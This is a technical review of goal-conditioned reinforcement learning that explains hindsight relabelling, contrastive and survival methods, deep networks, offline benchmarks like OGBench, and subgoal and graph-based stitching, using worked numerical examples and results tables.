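Early in training, an agent almost never reaches its commanded goal. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, nearly every episode gives the agent the same feedback, however close it came. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) use a game played on a row of n bits to show how fast this problem grows. The commanded goal is a particular pattern of 0s and 1s. The agent flips one bit per step and loses one point per step until the row matches the goal. A row of 13 bits has 8,192 possible patterns, and a row of 40 has about a trillion. Deep Q-learning, a standard method at the time, solved the game only up to 13 bits. More thorough exploration would hardly help with 40 bits, because no agent can visit a trillion patterns.

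### Turning a miss into a hit

A failed episode still shows how to reach the state where it ended. Hindsight experience replay learns from such episodes by relabelling their goals. Suppose a robot arm should push a box to the 50 cm mark on a table, but the box stops at 30 cm. The agent stores the push twice, once with 50 cm as the goal and once with 30 cm.

| Push | Box moves | Reward if the goal is 50 cm | Reward if the goal is 30 cm |
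|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 to 20 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 20 to 30 cm | −1 | 0 |

Q-learning moves each estimate Q(s,a,g) towards

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′,g),

the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With γ = 0.98 and the 30 cm goal, the third push is worth 0, as long as the arm can then leave the box alone. The second is worth −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1, and the first −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. With the 50 cm goal, the agent has only ever seen costs of 1 per step, so its estimates sink towards −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50 whatever it does. The relabelled copies are therefore the only ones that show it what pushing is good for. Because the goal is an input to the network, what the agent learns about 30 cm can then help it reach 50.

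The arm chose these pushes while trying to reach 50 cm, so the method needs an algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal.

Relabelling also needs a rule that maps any state to a goal that state achieves. For the box, the rule returns its position. Matthews and colleagues describe the usual assumption as one unique goal per state. The 2017 method strictly needs the rule to return only some goal the state achieves, but if a state achieves thirty goals at once, someone has to decide which to use.

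With relabelling, deep Q-learning solved the bit game up to 50 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues then tried three tasks with a simulated robot arm: pushing a box, hitting a puck so that it slides to a spot out of the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. A standard algorithm for continuous movements solved none of them by itself, but with relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly. The lifting task also needed half of its training episodes to begin with the box already in the gripper.

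Rewarding the arm instead for getting the box closer to the target failed on all three tasks in these experiments, with or without relabelling. Sometimes the arm learned not to touch the box at all, since a push in the wrong direction earned less reward than doing nothing.

The best substitute goals were positions that the object reached later in the same episode, with four or eight of them for each recorded step. Goals drawn from the whole of training did worst. The arm also learned faster when its commanded goals varied between episodes than when they were all the same, even if only that one goal mattered in the end. This is good evidence that practising many goals can help with each of them, at least when the goals differ only in position.

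### Telling real futures from random ones

Hindsight experience replay estimates the value of an action, such as a push, using its estimate for the next action, which may be wrong. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this dependence by training a network to distinguish states reached later in a trajectory from those reached in other trajectories.

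Their method uses two encoders. One turns a state and action into a list of numbers φ(s,a), and the other turns a goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and summing gives a score f(s,a,g), much as in Schaul and colleagues' value function. For each recorded state and action, the program picks a state g⁺ from later in the same trajectory, favouring those that came soon after, and a state g⁻ from the future of a random trajectory. Training then raises

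log σ(f(s,a,g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s,a,g⁻))),

where σ turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. The encoders do well if they give high scores to real futures and low scores to random ones.

The score turns out to work as a value function. If the reward is the chance of being at the goal on the next step, the value of an action is the discounted chance of being there in the future. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best possible score is

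f*(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ],

where p(g|s,a) is how often g turns up in the futures that follow action a, and p(g) is how often it turns up overall. Suppose a doorway makes up 5 per cent of all future states, 20 per cent of those after a step left and 10 per cent of those after a step right. The scores are log 4 and log 2, or about 1.39 and 0.69, so stepping left is better. The 5 per cent lowers or raises both scores equally and can't change the choice. The policy π(a|s,g) learns to pick actions with high scores, and nobody has to write a reward function.

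These frequencies mix episodes with different commanded goals. If the agent usually went through the doorway on its way to somewhere else, p(g|s,a) describes what tends to happen after a step left, which may differ from what would happen if the agent were trying to reach the doorway. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, in a world with finitely many states and a perfect score, each round of training still gives a policy that is better or at most slightly worse. But the proof requires the program to discard any trajectory that would have been much more or less likely under the goal it reached than under the commanded one. Discarding data sometimes hurt performance, so they left this step out of their main experiments, and the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested.

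The method still worked well. When given exact positions, it was the only one compared that solved a task in which a simulated arm moves an object from one bin to another. With camera images, its success rate stayed below 50 per cent on that task and on a pushing task, but the other methods made no progress on either. A method that learned a model of future states did better in a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, where the goal was only two coordinates.

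### Sixty-four layers instead of four

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, while those in language and vision can have hundreds. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested whether contrastive learning would let agents benefit from similar depth.

Their version replaces the product of the two lists with a distance. The score, in the form given in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

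f(s,a,g) = −‖φ(s,a) − ψ(g)‖,

so a goal scores higher the closer its encoding lies to that of the state and action. The network also has to pick the real future out of a whole batch instead of judging one pair at a time. With three candidates at distances 1, 3 and 3, it gives the nearest a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 2e⁻³), or about 79 per cent. If that one is the real future, training pushes the figure towards 100.

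Wang and colleagues grouped the layers in blocks of four to keep deep networks trainable. Each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. They deepened the policy and both encoders together. The tasks came from JaxGCRL, a collection of simulated robots that runs on graphics cards. An "ant" is a four-legged robot, and a "humanoid" has two legs and is much harder to keep upright. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the table gives the average number of those steps that the agent, or the object it had to move, spent near the goal.

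| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, moving an object between bins | 38 | 219 | 5.7 |
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Arm, hard pushing | 171 | 410 | 2.4 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 |
| Ant, Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Ant, Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid, U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
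| Humanoid, Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

Wang and colleagues report gains of 2 to 5 times in manipulation, over 20 times in long mazes and over 50 times with humanoids. These ratios need careful reading because the largest ones start from baselines near zero. In the humanoid's Big Maze, performance improved a thousandfold, but the agent was still near its goal for only 59 steps in 1,000. The result on open ground is far more impressive, because the humanoid went from almost complete failure to spending most of the episode at the goal.

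Performance often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising smoothly. The jump came at 8 layers for the ant in the Big Maze and at 64 for the humanoid in the U-Maze. On open ground, a humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself towards the goal, but with 16 layers it walked. In the U-Maze, where a wall blocks the way, the humanoid still tended to collapse with 64 layers but vaulted over the wall with 256. Results there kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although training time rose from 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024.

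Extra width helped much less than extra depth. On the three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared the two, going from 4 to 8 layers helped more than making each layer eight times wider. Extra depth also did very little for algorithms that build estimates out of other estimates, such as the widely used soft actor-critic. The 64-layer contrastive agent was the best method on 8 of the 10 tasks. The exceptions were the two humanoid mazes, where soft actor-critic learned faster at first and finished with about the same score. Training the deep agent takes several times longer, but on 7 of the 10 tasks it passed soft actor-critic's final score in less time than soft actor-critic took to reach it.

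A deeper network might do better because it learns more from the same data or because it collects better data. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues let one network act and trained two others, one deep and one shallow, on the experience it gathered. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the acting network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. So depth helps in both ways, and a large network can't make up for experience that doesn't cover the relevant parts of the environment. They also found little benefit from depth when agents learned only from a fixed set of recorded experience.

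In one experiment, the ant trained in a U-shaped maze with goals at most 3 units from its starting point, and was then tested on goals up to 6 units away. With a 4-layer network it reached only the nearest of these, at 4 units, but with 64 layers it sometimes reached the farthest. This is evidence of stitching, in which the agent joins short routes into a longer one it has never practised. However, the ant had trained in the same maze, and only the combination of start and goal was new.

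### How much of the gain needs depth?

Later work has reached similar scores with much smaller networks. In *ANCRe* (2026), a 16-layer network that learned where to place its shortcut connections matched or beat an ordinary 64-layer one. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), a 2-layer network whose encoder took in three actions at once did about as well in the ant's Hardest Maze as a 16-layer network whose encoder took in one. The agents in *Arrive and Survive* (2026) also learned from a one-bit signal of failure, and with 8 layers they matched or beat the earlier 64-layer agents on every task in the depth comparison, though more depth still helped them on the hardest humanoid tasks. Depth seems to have partly made up for weaknesses elsewhere in the method, so the critical depths probably reflect the training recipe as much as task difficulty.

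Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the network predicts. Instead of asking whether a goal lies in the future, their method estimates when the agent will get there. For every step t, the network gives the chance h(t) that the agent arrives at that step if it hasn't arrived before. If h is 0.2 at each step, the chance that it is still on its way after three steps is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The value of an action is

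Q = −Σ_t γ^t Pr(T > t),

where T is the arrival time. Without the discount, this would be minus the expected time to the goal. Failed attempts are useful here as well. An episode that ends after 50 steps without reaching a goal still shows that getting there takes more than 50 steps.

An agent that only minimises its arrival time has no reason to stop when it arrives. With a 32-layer network, the humanoid reached its goal in every episode, but it lunged at full speed and fell over, so it spent almost no time there. A robot arm hit its cube so hard that the cube shot past the target. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues fixed this by counting a goal as reached only after the agent had stayed there for several steps in a row. When they required 32 steps, the humanoid slowed down on approach and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the goal.

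This result affects how the other studies should be read, because the policy had a success rate of 100 per cent even though it left the robot lying on the floor. Someone who sends a robot to a location presumably also wants it to be standing when it arrives, which the success rate did not measure.

Survival learning with 32 layers clearly beat the 64-layer contrastive agent in 7 of 12 environments. In the ant mazes from U4 to Hardest, the survival learning agent spent about 800 of 1,000 steps at its goal, two to four times as many as the contrastive agent. The two methods did about equally well in the humanoid mazes. Survival learning did worse on the hard pushing task, where the arm seldom touched the cube by chance, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

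When Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues made the ant's Big Maze four times larger and retrained both agents, survival learning still succeeded over 80 per cent of the time, while contrastive learning succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time. They suspect that the contrastive loss caused the poorer result, because it spreads encodings evenly and so pushes similar states apart, which could destroy the information about distance needed on long routes. The comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, since the two methods also differ in how they use time and in parts of the network. It does show that contrastive learning with 64 layers had not reached the limit of what these simulated bodies could do.

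### Learning about all 512 goals from every step

In all of these tasks, a goal is the position of a body or an object, so each state achieves exactly one. In the survival game Craftax, a state can achieve several goals at once. For example, an agent can have a stone pickaxe, hold five pieces of wood and stand beside a furnace, and each of these is one of Matthews and colleagues' 512 goals. Contrastive learning can't directly handle states that achieve several goals. Matthews and colleagues adapted hindsight replay by relabelling with goals drawn at random from those achieved and from the full set, but this helped only slightly on the full game.

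Kaelbling's 1993 algorithm updated its table for every goal after each step. Doing the same with a network that takes the goal as input would mean running it on 512 copies of each step. Matthews and colleagues avoid this with a method they call Learning Everything all at Once, or LEO. Their network sees only the state and outputs a value for every action under every goal. After a step from s to s′, each goal's value moves towards

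R(s′,g) + γ max_a′ Q_g(s′,a′),

and one pass through the network is enough for all 512. When the agent picks up its fifth piece of wood, for example, the goal of holding five earns a reward, and the goal of holding six gets a better estimate of how close it now is. The commanded goal plays no part in the update. LEO ran 34 per cent slower than learning about one goal at a time, but it processed experience about 264 times as fast as relabelling with every goal.

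On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, this speed brought little advantage, and PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only about the commanded goal, did better than LEO. On the full game, LEO did much better than PPO. Matthews and colleagues then varied the number of goals in the full game. PPO got steadily worse as they added goals, while LEO's performance stayed level beyond about 150. This makes sense because the agent misses the commanded goal in most episodes, and PPO learns very little from a miss.

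Because the goal enters only at the output, LEO has to spread its capacity over all 512 goals, which hurts it on some easy ones. The remedy is to train a second network, which receives the goal as input, on the same experience. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted sum of the two networks' estimates:

Q = 0.3 Q_LEO + 0.7 Q_input.

Suppose the agent has never succeeded when commanded to collect coal, though it has picked some up by accident. The goal-input network gives every action a value near 0. If LEO gives 0.2 to digging and 0.1 to walking away, the weighted sums (0.7 for the goal-input network and 0.3 for LEO) are about 0.06 and 0.03, so the agent digs. After a few successes, the goal-input network can learn from them, and its larger weight gives it more influence than LEO over the agent's choice. If it now gives 0.5 to digging here and 0.9 to digging one square over, while LEO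 gives 0.5 and 0.4, the sums are 0.5 and 0.75, so the agent moves over.

Matthews and colleagues saw this happen with coal in the simpler game. LEO learned to collect coal early but badly, and the goal-input network then overtook LEO. A goal-input network trained alone never learned to collect coal. A second version, in which LEO's preferred actions guide a PPO agent, had by far the best average on the full game.

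The results for individual goals are less encouraging. After a billion steps, the weighted-sum version could collect one piece of wood every time, one piece of coal 57 per cent of the time and one piece of iron 1 per cent of the time. It reached the first level below ground in 20 per cent of attempts and the second in none, and over half of the 512 goals had a success rate of zero. Some of these failures were on goals that are not very meaningful, such as holding between 95 and 99 torches, but they also include making any iron tool, which the game requires for real progress.

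The average depends heavily on how people count goals, and the same agent could have scored much higher or lower on a different list. Standing next to grass counts as four goals, one for each side, and so does standing next to a cow. The agent succeeded in holding exactly two arrows in 81 per cent of attempts but exactly one in only 1 per cent, presumably because the game makes arrows in pairs.

Training on more goals can also make a particular goal easier to learn. The success rate for making a stone pickaxe tended to rise with the size of the goal set, probably because goals such as collecting wood served as stepping stones. This supports broad training, though the benefit depends on the set including goals of intermediate difficulty. With ordinary methods, an agent learns little from commands it can't yet carry out, so Matthews and colleagues drew commands only from goals the agent had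 already reached at least once.

### Simulated bodies and familiar goals

Only one of these studies, by Andrychowicz and colleagues, tested its agent on a physical robot. They moved their lifting policy from the simulator to a real arm and used a separate network to locate the box from camera images. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts, and in 5 of 5 after they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre in its observations. Five attempts can show that the transfer is possible but are too few to estimate its reliability well.

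The deep contrastive agents would be much harder to train outside a simulator. They needed 100 to 400 million steps, which is at least 100,000 full episodes, and a physical humanoid that learned by throwing itself at its target would break before completing many of them. The field still relies on simulated tests. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (October 2026) uses simulated ants, humanoids and cube-building tasks.

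The experimenters also decide what a goal is. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) sets the ant's goal at a fixed distance in a random direction on open ground, and uses one of six cells as the goal in the U-shaped maze. On open ground, an ant that ignored its command would rarely find the goal, so high scores there are good evidence of controllability. The maze is a weaker test, because an ant that ran from one end to the other regardless of its command could pass through all six cells and count as successful every time. Time spent at the goal would reveal this, which is another reason to prefer that measure.

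A goal position also leaves out most of what a person might care about. The humanoid that vaulted the wall obeyed its command, which specified a destination but no rule about how to reach it. Such a rule would require a different kind of goal, and the position-based methods have no obvious way to derive one from a recorded state.

Above all, the test goals are close to the training goals. In the hindsight experiments, the arm was trained and tested on targets from the same area of the table. The ant's longer routes ran through a maze it had already trained in, and in the enlarged maze both agents trained from scratch. None of these experiments put a trained agent in a maze with a new layout. Craftax generates a new world for every episode, so its agents have to handle unfamiliar surroundings, but their goals still come from a fixed list. LEO by itself can't accept a 513th goal without a new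 output and further training.

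## Benchmarks on recorded data: joining fragments and reaching distant goals

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't fill gaps in its experience by trying again, as an agent in a simulator can, and the recordings connect only a small share of the possible starts and goals. A maze with 1,000 positions has 999,000 ordered pairs of start and goal, and a trajectory that passes once through 100 positions connects at most 4,950 of them. An agent that can reach every goal from every start must therefore have learned more than the recorded routes.

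Much of this depends on stitching together parts of different recordings. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) point out in *OGBench* that stitching is necessary even when every recording is perfect. For example, a thousand flawless recordings of a robot arm moving one cube never show it moving two in a row.

### From A to C

Suppose a dataset holds three one-step recordings. In the first, the agent goes left from A to B. In the second, it goes right from A to D, a dead end. In the third, it goes forward from B to C. The command is to go from A to C, which lies just behind the wall at D.

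The simplest method is goal-conditioned supervised learning, which imitates relabelled data. It takes each recorded state and action, picks a later state from the same trajectory as the goal, and trains the policy to make the recorded action more likely. The three recordings give three examples:

- at A with goal B, go left
- at A with goal D, go right
- at B with goal C, go forward.

No example combines A with C, so the network has to generalise from similar goals. C's coordinates are close to D's, so it may well go right. More recordings of the same three trips would not help.

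Q-learning can solve the problem by pairing recorded steps with goals from other trajectories. With a reward of 1 for arriving at C and a discount of 0.9, the updates give

Q(B, forward, C) = 1

Q(A, left, C) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Q(A, right, C) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.

The value of reaching C moves backward to B, and from there into a recording that never went near C. The agent goes left.

Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, note that choosing those extra goals at random produces many pairs that are impossible to achieve. Others are possible but come with a bad action, such as going right from A with C as the goal. This matters because most methods for fixed datasets also pull the policy towards recorded actions, to keep it from trying actions the data don't cover. They trained a classifier to estimate from the Q-value whether a goal is reachable,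 and more often drew goals that were likely to be reachable. On one task with a simulated hand and a block, this improved performance by nearly 50 per cent relative to the baseline.

Imitation can also work if it gets better goals. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, trained a model to generate states that the agent might reach later if it could switch between recordings. The model M satisfies

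M(·|s,a) = (1 − γ) P(·|s,a) + γ E[M(·|s′,a′)],

where P gives the next state and a′ is an action recorded at s′. With γ = 0.9, the imagined goal after going left from A is B a tenth of the time. Otherwise it comes from B's own future, which contains C. The policy can now train on "at A with goal C, go left". On navigation tasks that require stitching, adding such goals raised the average success rate from 31 to 79 per cent. It rose from 29 to 56 per cent on tasks with images and from 13 to 52 on manipulation tasks. The weakness of plain imitation therefore lies largely in the goals it trains on. The repair still depends on a backward update, which has moved from the value function into the model that imagines goals.

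### Mazes, cubes and puzzles

OGBench is a set of simulated tasks for testing these abilities, with 85 datasets in 8 types of environment. In the mazes, the agent controls a point, an ant or a humanoid. The longest route in the giant maze takes a humanoid about 3,000 steps. In the cube tasks, a robot arm moves, swaps or stacks up to four cubes. In the puzzles, it presses buttons on a grid, and each press flips the colour of that button and its neighbours. The largest grid has 24 buttons and up to 16.8 million colour patterns, and some of its goals need more than 20 presses. Other tasks involve drawers and windows with locks, an ant that dribbles a ball, and drawing with simulated powders.

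Scripted controllers produced the maze and robot-arm recordings without regard to the test goals. The arm, for instance, picks up random cubes and puts them in random places. Each maze comes with a dataset of long recordings, in which the agent travels between random points, and a stitching dataset of short ones. Each trajectory in the stitching dataset covers at most 4 cells, and the agent may have to join up to 8 of these trajectories to reach a test goal.

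Each task has five fixed start-goal pairs. The agent attempts each pair many times with small random changes, and its score is the average success rate. A score of 20 can therefore mean that the agent always reaches one goal and never reaches the other four.

Park and colleagues tested six methods. With long recordings, an ant trained by imitation succeeded in 29 per cent of attempts in the medium maze and none in the giant one. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns only from what came later in the same trajectory, succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts in the medium maze with long recordings, but only 53 per cent with the short recordings in the stitching data. HIQL, which updates values backward and also uses subgoals, fell only from 96 to 94 per cent in the same comparison. In the giant maze, however, it fell from 65 to 2 per cent.

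The effect of length is even clearer in the cube tasks, where the best score fell from 68 per cent with one cube to 40 with two, 4 with three and 0 with four.

Backward updates can also join recordings that should stay separate. In one maze, teleporters send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. A method that learns only the values of states can treat a lucky exit as if the agent had chosen it. HIQL scored 91 in the ordinary large maze but 42 in the teleporter maze of the same size. The score for contrastive learning, which averages over the recorded outcomes, fell less, from 83 to 53.

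### How errors grow with distance

Each backward update uses the network's own estimate for the next state, and copies any error in it. Suppose every update adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction. After 4,096 steps the total is about 41. An n-step return reduces the number of updates by summing n recorded rewards before it consults the network:

r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γ^n Q(s_n, a_n, g).

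With n = 64, the value crosses the same distance in 64 updates, and the total error is about 0.64.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a task like a combination lock. The agent faces up to 4,096 states in a row, each with one correct action out of two, and a mistake sends it back to the start. The training data covered the whole task, so missing data could not explain a failure. Ordinary Q-learning got worse faster than the 64-step version as the lock grew longer. Both versions fitted their training targets about equally well, but the ordinary version's value estimates were much less accurate, with errors that grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all. This is strong evidence that errors accumulate, at least in a task built to expose the problem.

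Long recorded returns have a drawback too. If the recorded agent takes a good first step and then wanders in a circle, the n-step return undervalues the first step because of the detour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) avoids this with a model that directly predicts the state the current policy would reach n steps later. On 100 OGBench tasks, the method's average success rate was 14 per cent higher than the strongest rival's. But each agent learned a single fixed task from rewards, so the result measures performance over long horizons, not the ability to follow commands.

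### A billion recorded steps

More data might overcome these errors. Park and colleagues tested this on four of the hardest tasks they could build from OGBench: eight cubes, puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and the humanoid in the giant maze. They trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion recorded steps, while earlier studies had typically used about 1 million. They also made the tasks easier in every respect except length. They gave the agent a short description of the goal and exact positions instead of images, and removed test goals that might have been out of distribution.

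None of the four standard methods tested (one based on imitation, one contrastive and two based on backward updates) solved all four tasks. Scores often levelled off far below 100 per cent, and with eight cubes every method failed completely, even with a billion steps. Using networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million weights and eight days of training, improved results on some tasks but solved none of the hardest. Wang and colleagues similarly found that deeper networks brought little benefit on fixed data.

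Shortening the horizon worked much better. With the same network and training objective, replacing one-step updates with n-step returns greatly improved results on many of the tasks. A two-level policy had some success with eight cubes, where the single-level imitator had none. Park and colleagues combined both ideas in a method called SHARSA. An imitator trained on the recordings proposes several subgoals n steps ahead, a value function picks the most promising one for reaching the final goal, and a low-level policy moves towards it. If the goal is 3,000 steps away and each jump covers 50, the value has to pass through 60 updates instead of 3,000.

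SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods with nontrivial success on all four tasks, but no method mastered all four, and more data sometimes failed to improve the score. Park and colleagues argue that the recordings were sufficient because data from the same kind of script were enough to solve easier versions, with two cubes and with 16 buttons. This argument is not quite conclusive, since eight cubes have vastly more arrangements than two. The success of shorter horizons is better evidence because it came from the same recordings. It shows that the standard methods left much of the data unused, but not that the data contain everything needed for a perfect score.

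### Why a subgoal helps

HIQL uses one value function to train two policies. The high-level policy looks at the state and the final goal and proposes a state k steps ahead. The low-level policy then chooses actions to reach that subgoal. Both learn by imitation, with more weight on recorded stretches that made progress. A high-level example has the weight

exp(β [V(s_{t+k}, g) − V(s_t, g)]).

If values are measured in steps to the goal and β is 0.1, a stretch that brings the agent 10 steps closer gets a weight of about 2.7, and one that takes it 10 steps further away gets 0.37.

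Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this helps with a calculation from the original work on HIQL. An agent stands on a line with its goal 100 steps to the right, and each value estimate has a random error of about 10 per cent of the distance. A single-level policy compares the positions one step to either side, which are 99 and 101 steps from the goal. These distances differ by 2 steps, but the typical error in the estimated difference is 14, so the agent goes the wrong way 44 per cent of the time.

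With subgoals 10 steps away, the candidates are 90 and 110 steps from the goal. The difference is now 20 steps, with almost the same error, so the high-level policy chooses wrongly only 8 per cent of the time. The low-level policy compares distances of 9 and 11 steps, where errors are small, and is also wrong 8 per cent of the time. Together they send the agent the wrong way in about 15 per cent of steps. Two levels therefore extend the range over which a noisy value function is useful, but the high-level choice is again wrong 44 per cent of the time if the goal is 1,000 steps away.

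### Searching a graph of recorded states

Baek, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the high-level policy with a route planner. They first trained a network ψ to map states into a space where the distance ‖ψ(s) − ψ(g)‖ approximates the number of steps between s and g. Nearby points on opposite sides of a maze wall are therefore far apart in this space.

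The program then groups recorded states into clusters about 8 steps apart and treats the centre of each cluster as a node. It links nodes that lie within 8 steps of each other, even if no recording went from one to the other. In the example with A, B and C, the end of one recording and the start of another fall into the same cluster at B, which joins the two. When a command arrives, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the distance from every node to the goal. At each step, the agent chooses the nearby node with the shortest total route, and the low-level policy heads for it.

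For the ant's giant maze, the stitching dataset held a million states. A filter kept the 8 per cent of states from which the recorded ant had made efficient progress, and these produced a graph of 1,966 nodes. The agent scored 88, whereas HIQL scored 1 in the same study. Without the filter, the graph had 3,490 nodes and the agent scored 75. With nodes 16 steps apart, the agent scored 69.

The recordings therefore contained the pieces of the routes, and HIQL had failed to join them. The graph method is harder to extend to other tasks. It can only route through states that resemble recorded ones, and most of the patterns in a 24-button puzzle appear in no recording. It also treats the distance between two states as the same in both directions, which is reasonable in a maze but wrong for actions that are hard to undo. With camera images, the graph scored 56 in the giant maze. In the large maze,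 with recordings of random wandering, it scored 94 with exact positions but 15 with images.

### Generating subgoals and representing goals

Zhang and colleagues kept a learned high-level policy but stopped using values to train it. Their generator starts from random noise and turns it, in a series of small corrections, into a state that could follow k steps later. One network learns to make the corrections v both with the goal and without it. When the agent acts, the program exaggerates the difference between the two:

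v(without goal) + ω [v(with goal) − v(without goal)].

Suppose that recordings from a junction go left and right equally often overall, but 60 per cent go right when the goal is known. With ω = 1, the generator produces a right turn 60 per cent of the time. In the idealised version of the method, this rises to about 77 per cent with ω = 3 and 98 per cent with ω = 10.

Too much exaggeration produces subgoals that the agent can't reach. In the ant's giant maze, success was 46 per cent with ω = 1, 69 per cent with ω = 3 and 27 per cent with ω = 10. The share of subgoals that were both valid and reached fell from 69 to 62 to 41 per cent across the same three values.

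In the same study, the method scored 66 and HIQL 5 with long recordings of the humanoid in the giant maze. OTA, which still chooses subgoals by value but improves the value estimates, scored 81. Noisy values are a problem, but removing them from the high level is evidently not the only solution, or always the best one.

*Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the network represents goals. It builds on HIQL, whose high-level policy proposes codes for subgoals instead of full states. If similar situations get unrelated codes, what the agent learns about one goal helps little with another. The encoder therefore processes four versions of each example: the current state with the goal, a later state with the same goal, and two versions with altered images. Training pulls the four codes towards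 their average by penalising their average squared distance from it. If the four codes have the values 1, 1, 1 and 5 for the same entry, the average is 2 and the penalty for that entry is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3.

An encoder could reduce this penalty to zero by giving every goal the same code. A second penalty prevents this by spreading the codes out in a bell-shaped distribution. Dong and colleagues also replaced HIQL's policies, which can represent only one cluster of good subgoals, with generators that can represent several. They report strong results on OGBench, whether the input is exact positions or images. These results are evidence of transfer to new pairings of state and goal, but not to new kinds of goal, because the test goals come from the same environments as the recordings.

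### Which tasks remain hard

The table gives success rates in per cent. The 2024 columns come from the original OGBench study. A dash marks a task that the later study left out of its main comparisons.

| Task | Imitation, 2024 | Best of six methods, 2024 | Baek and colleagues, 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze, long recordings | 29 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Ant, giant maze, long recordings | 0 | 65 | 78 | 69 |
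| Ant, giant maze, short recordings | 0 | 2 | 88 | – |
| Humanoid, giant maze, long recordings | 0 | 12 | – | 66 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short recordings | 0 | 3 | – | – |
| Ant dribbling a ball, medium maze | 2 | 13 | – | 15 |
| Drawer, window and locks | 5 | 51 | 74 | 63 |
| One cube | 6 | 68 | – | 41 |
| Two cubes | 1 | 40 | – | 31 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Puzzle, 9 buttons | 2 | 95 | – | 13 |
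| Puzzle, 16 buttons | 0 | 26 | – | 28 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 0 | 12 | – | – |

Progress has been fast in the mazes and much slower where the agent has to rearrange objects. Rearranging four cubes, solving the largest puzzle and dribbling a ball through a maze remain largely unsolved with datasets of ordinary size. So does navigating the humanoid maze from camera images, where none of the six original methods scored above 1 per cent.

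The column of best scores also makes the field look more advanced than it is, because different methods produced the scores. A method without subgoals scored 95 on the 9-button puzzle, while diffusion subgoal planning, which is much better in the humanoid maze, scored 13. Anyone using one learning method for all these tasks would get poor results on some of them.

High scores are fairly good evidence of controllability, because the recordings don't tie particular scenes to particular goals, and an arm that didn't follow its command would almost never produce the requested arrangement of several cubes.

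These benchmarks provide more limited evidence of generality. Each goal is a complete state of the simulated world, so they don't test whether an agent understands an instruction. An episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so a humanoid that lunges and falls, as in the survival learning experiments, still counts as successful. The recordings come from tidy scripts, although some datasets add noise, and the agent never has to control a physical robot. As in the earlier maze experiments, the layout and the set of objects are the same in training and testing, so stitching only helps the agent find new routes through a familiar environment.

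## Pretraining without rewards: humanoids that accept goals, motions or rewards

A reward function can express a command such as "walk backwards with both arms raised", which no single pose can specify. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first trains without rewards and learns for itself how to reduce a reward function to a short list of numbers. A person then supplies a reward function, and the agent returns a policy for it with no further training. Researchers often call such an agent a behavioural foundation model.

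### Where a policy spends its time

The method rests on a quantity called the successor measure. For a policy π, it is the discounted time the agent will spend in each state s′ if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards:

M^π(s′|s,a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_{t+1} = s′ | s, a, π).

A hypothetical humanoid has only three states: lying, sitting and standing. At each step it can move up one posture, move down one or stay. The discount γ is 0.5. The humanoid starts lying down, moves up, and then follows a policy of rising until it stands. It is sitting after the first step, which counts as 1. It is standing after every later step, and those steps count as 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1. In the order lying, sitting, standing, M is therefore (0, 1, 1).

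Multiplying M by any reward and summing gives the value of the action under that reward:

Q_r(s,a) = Σ_s′ M^π(s′|s,a) r(s′).

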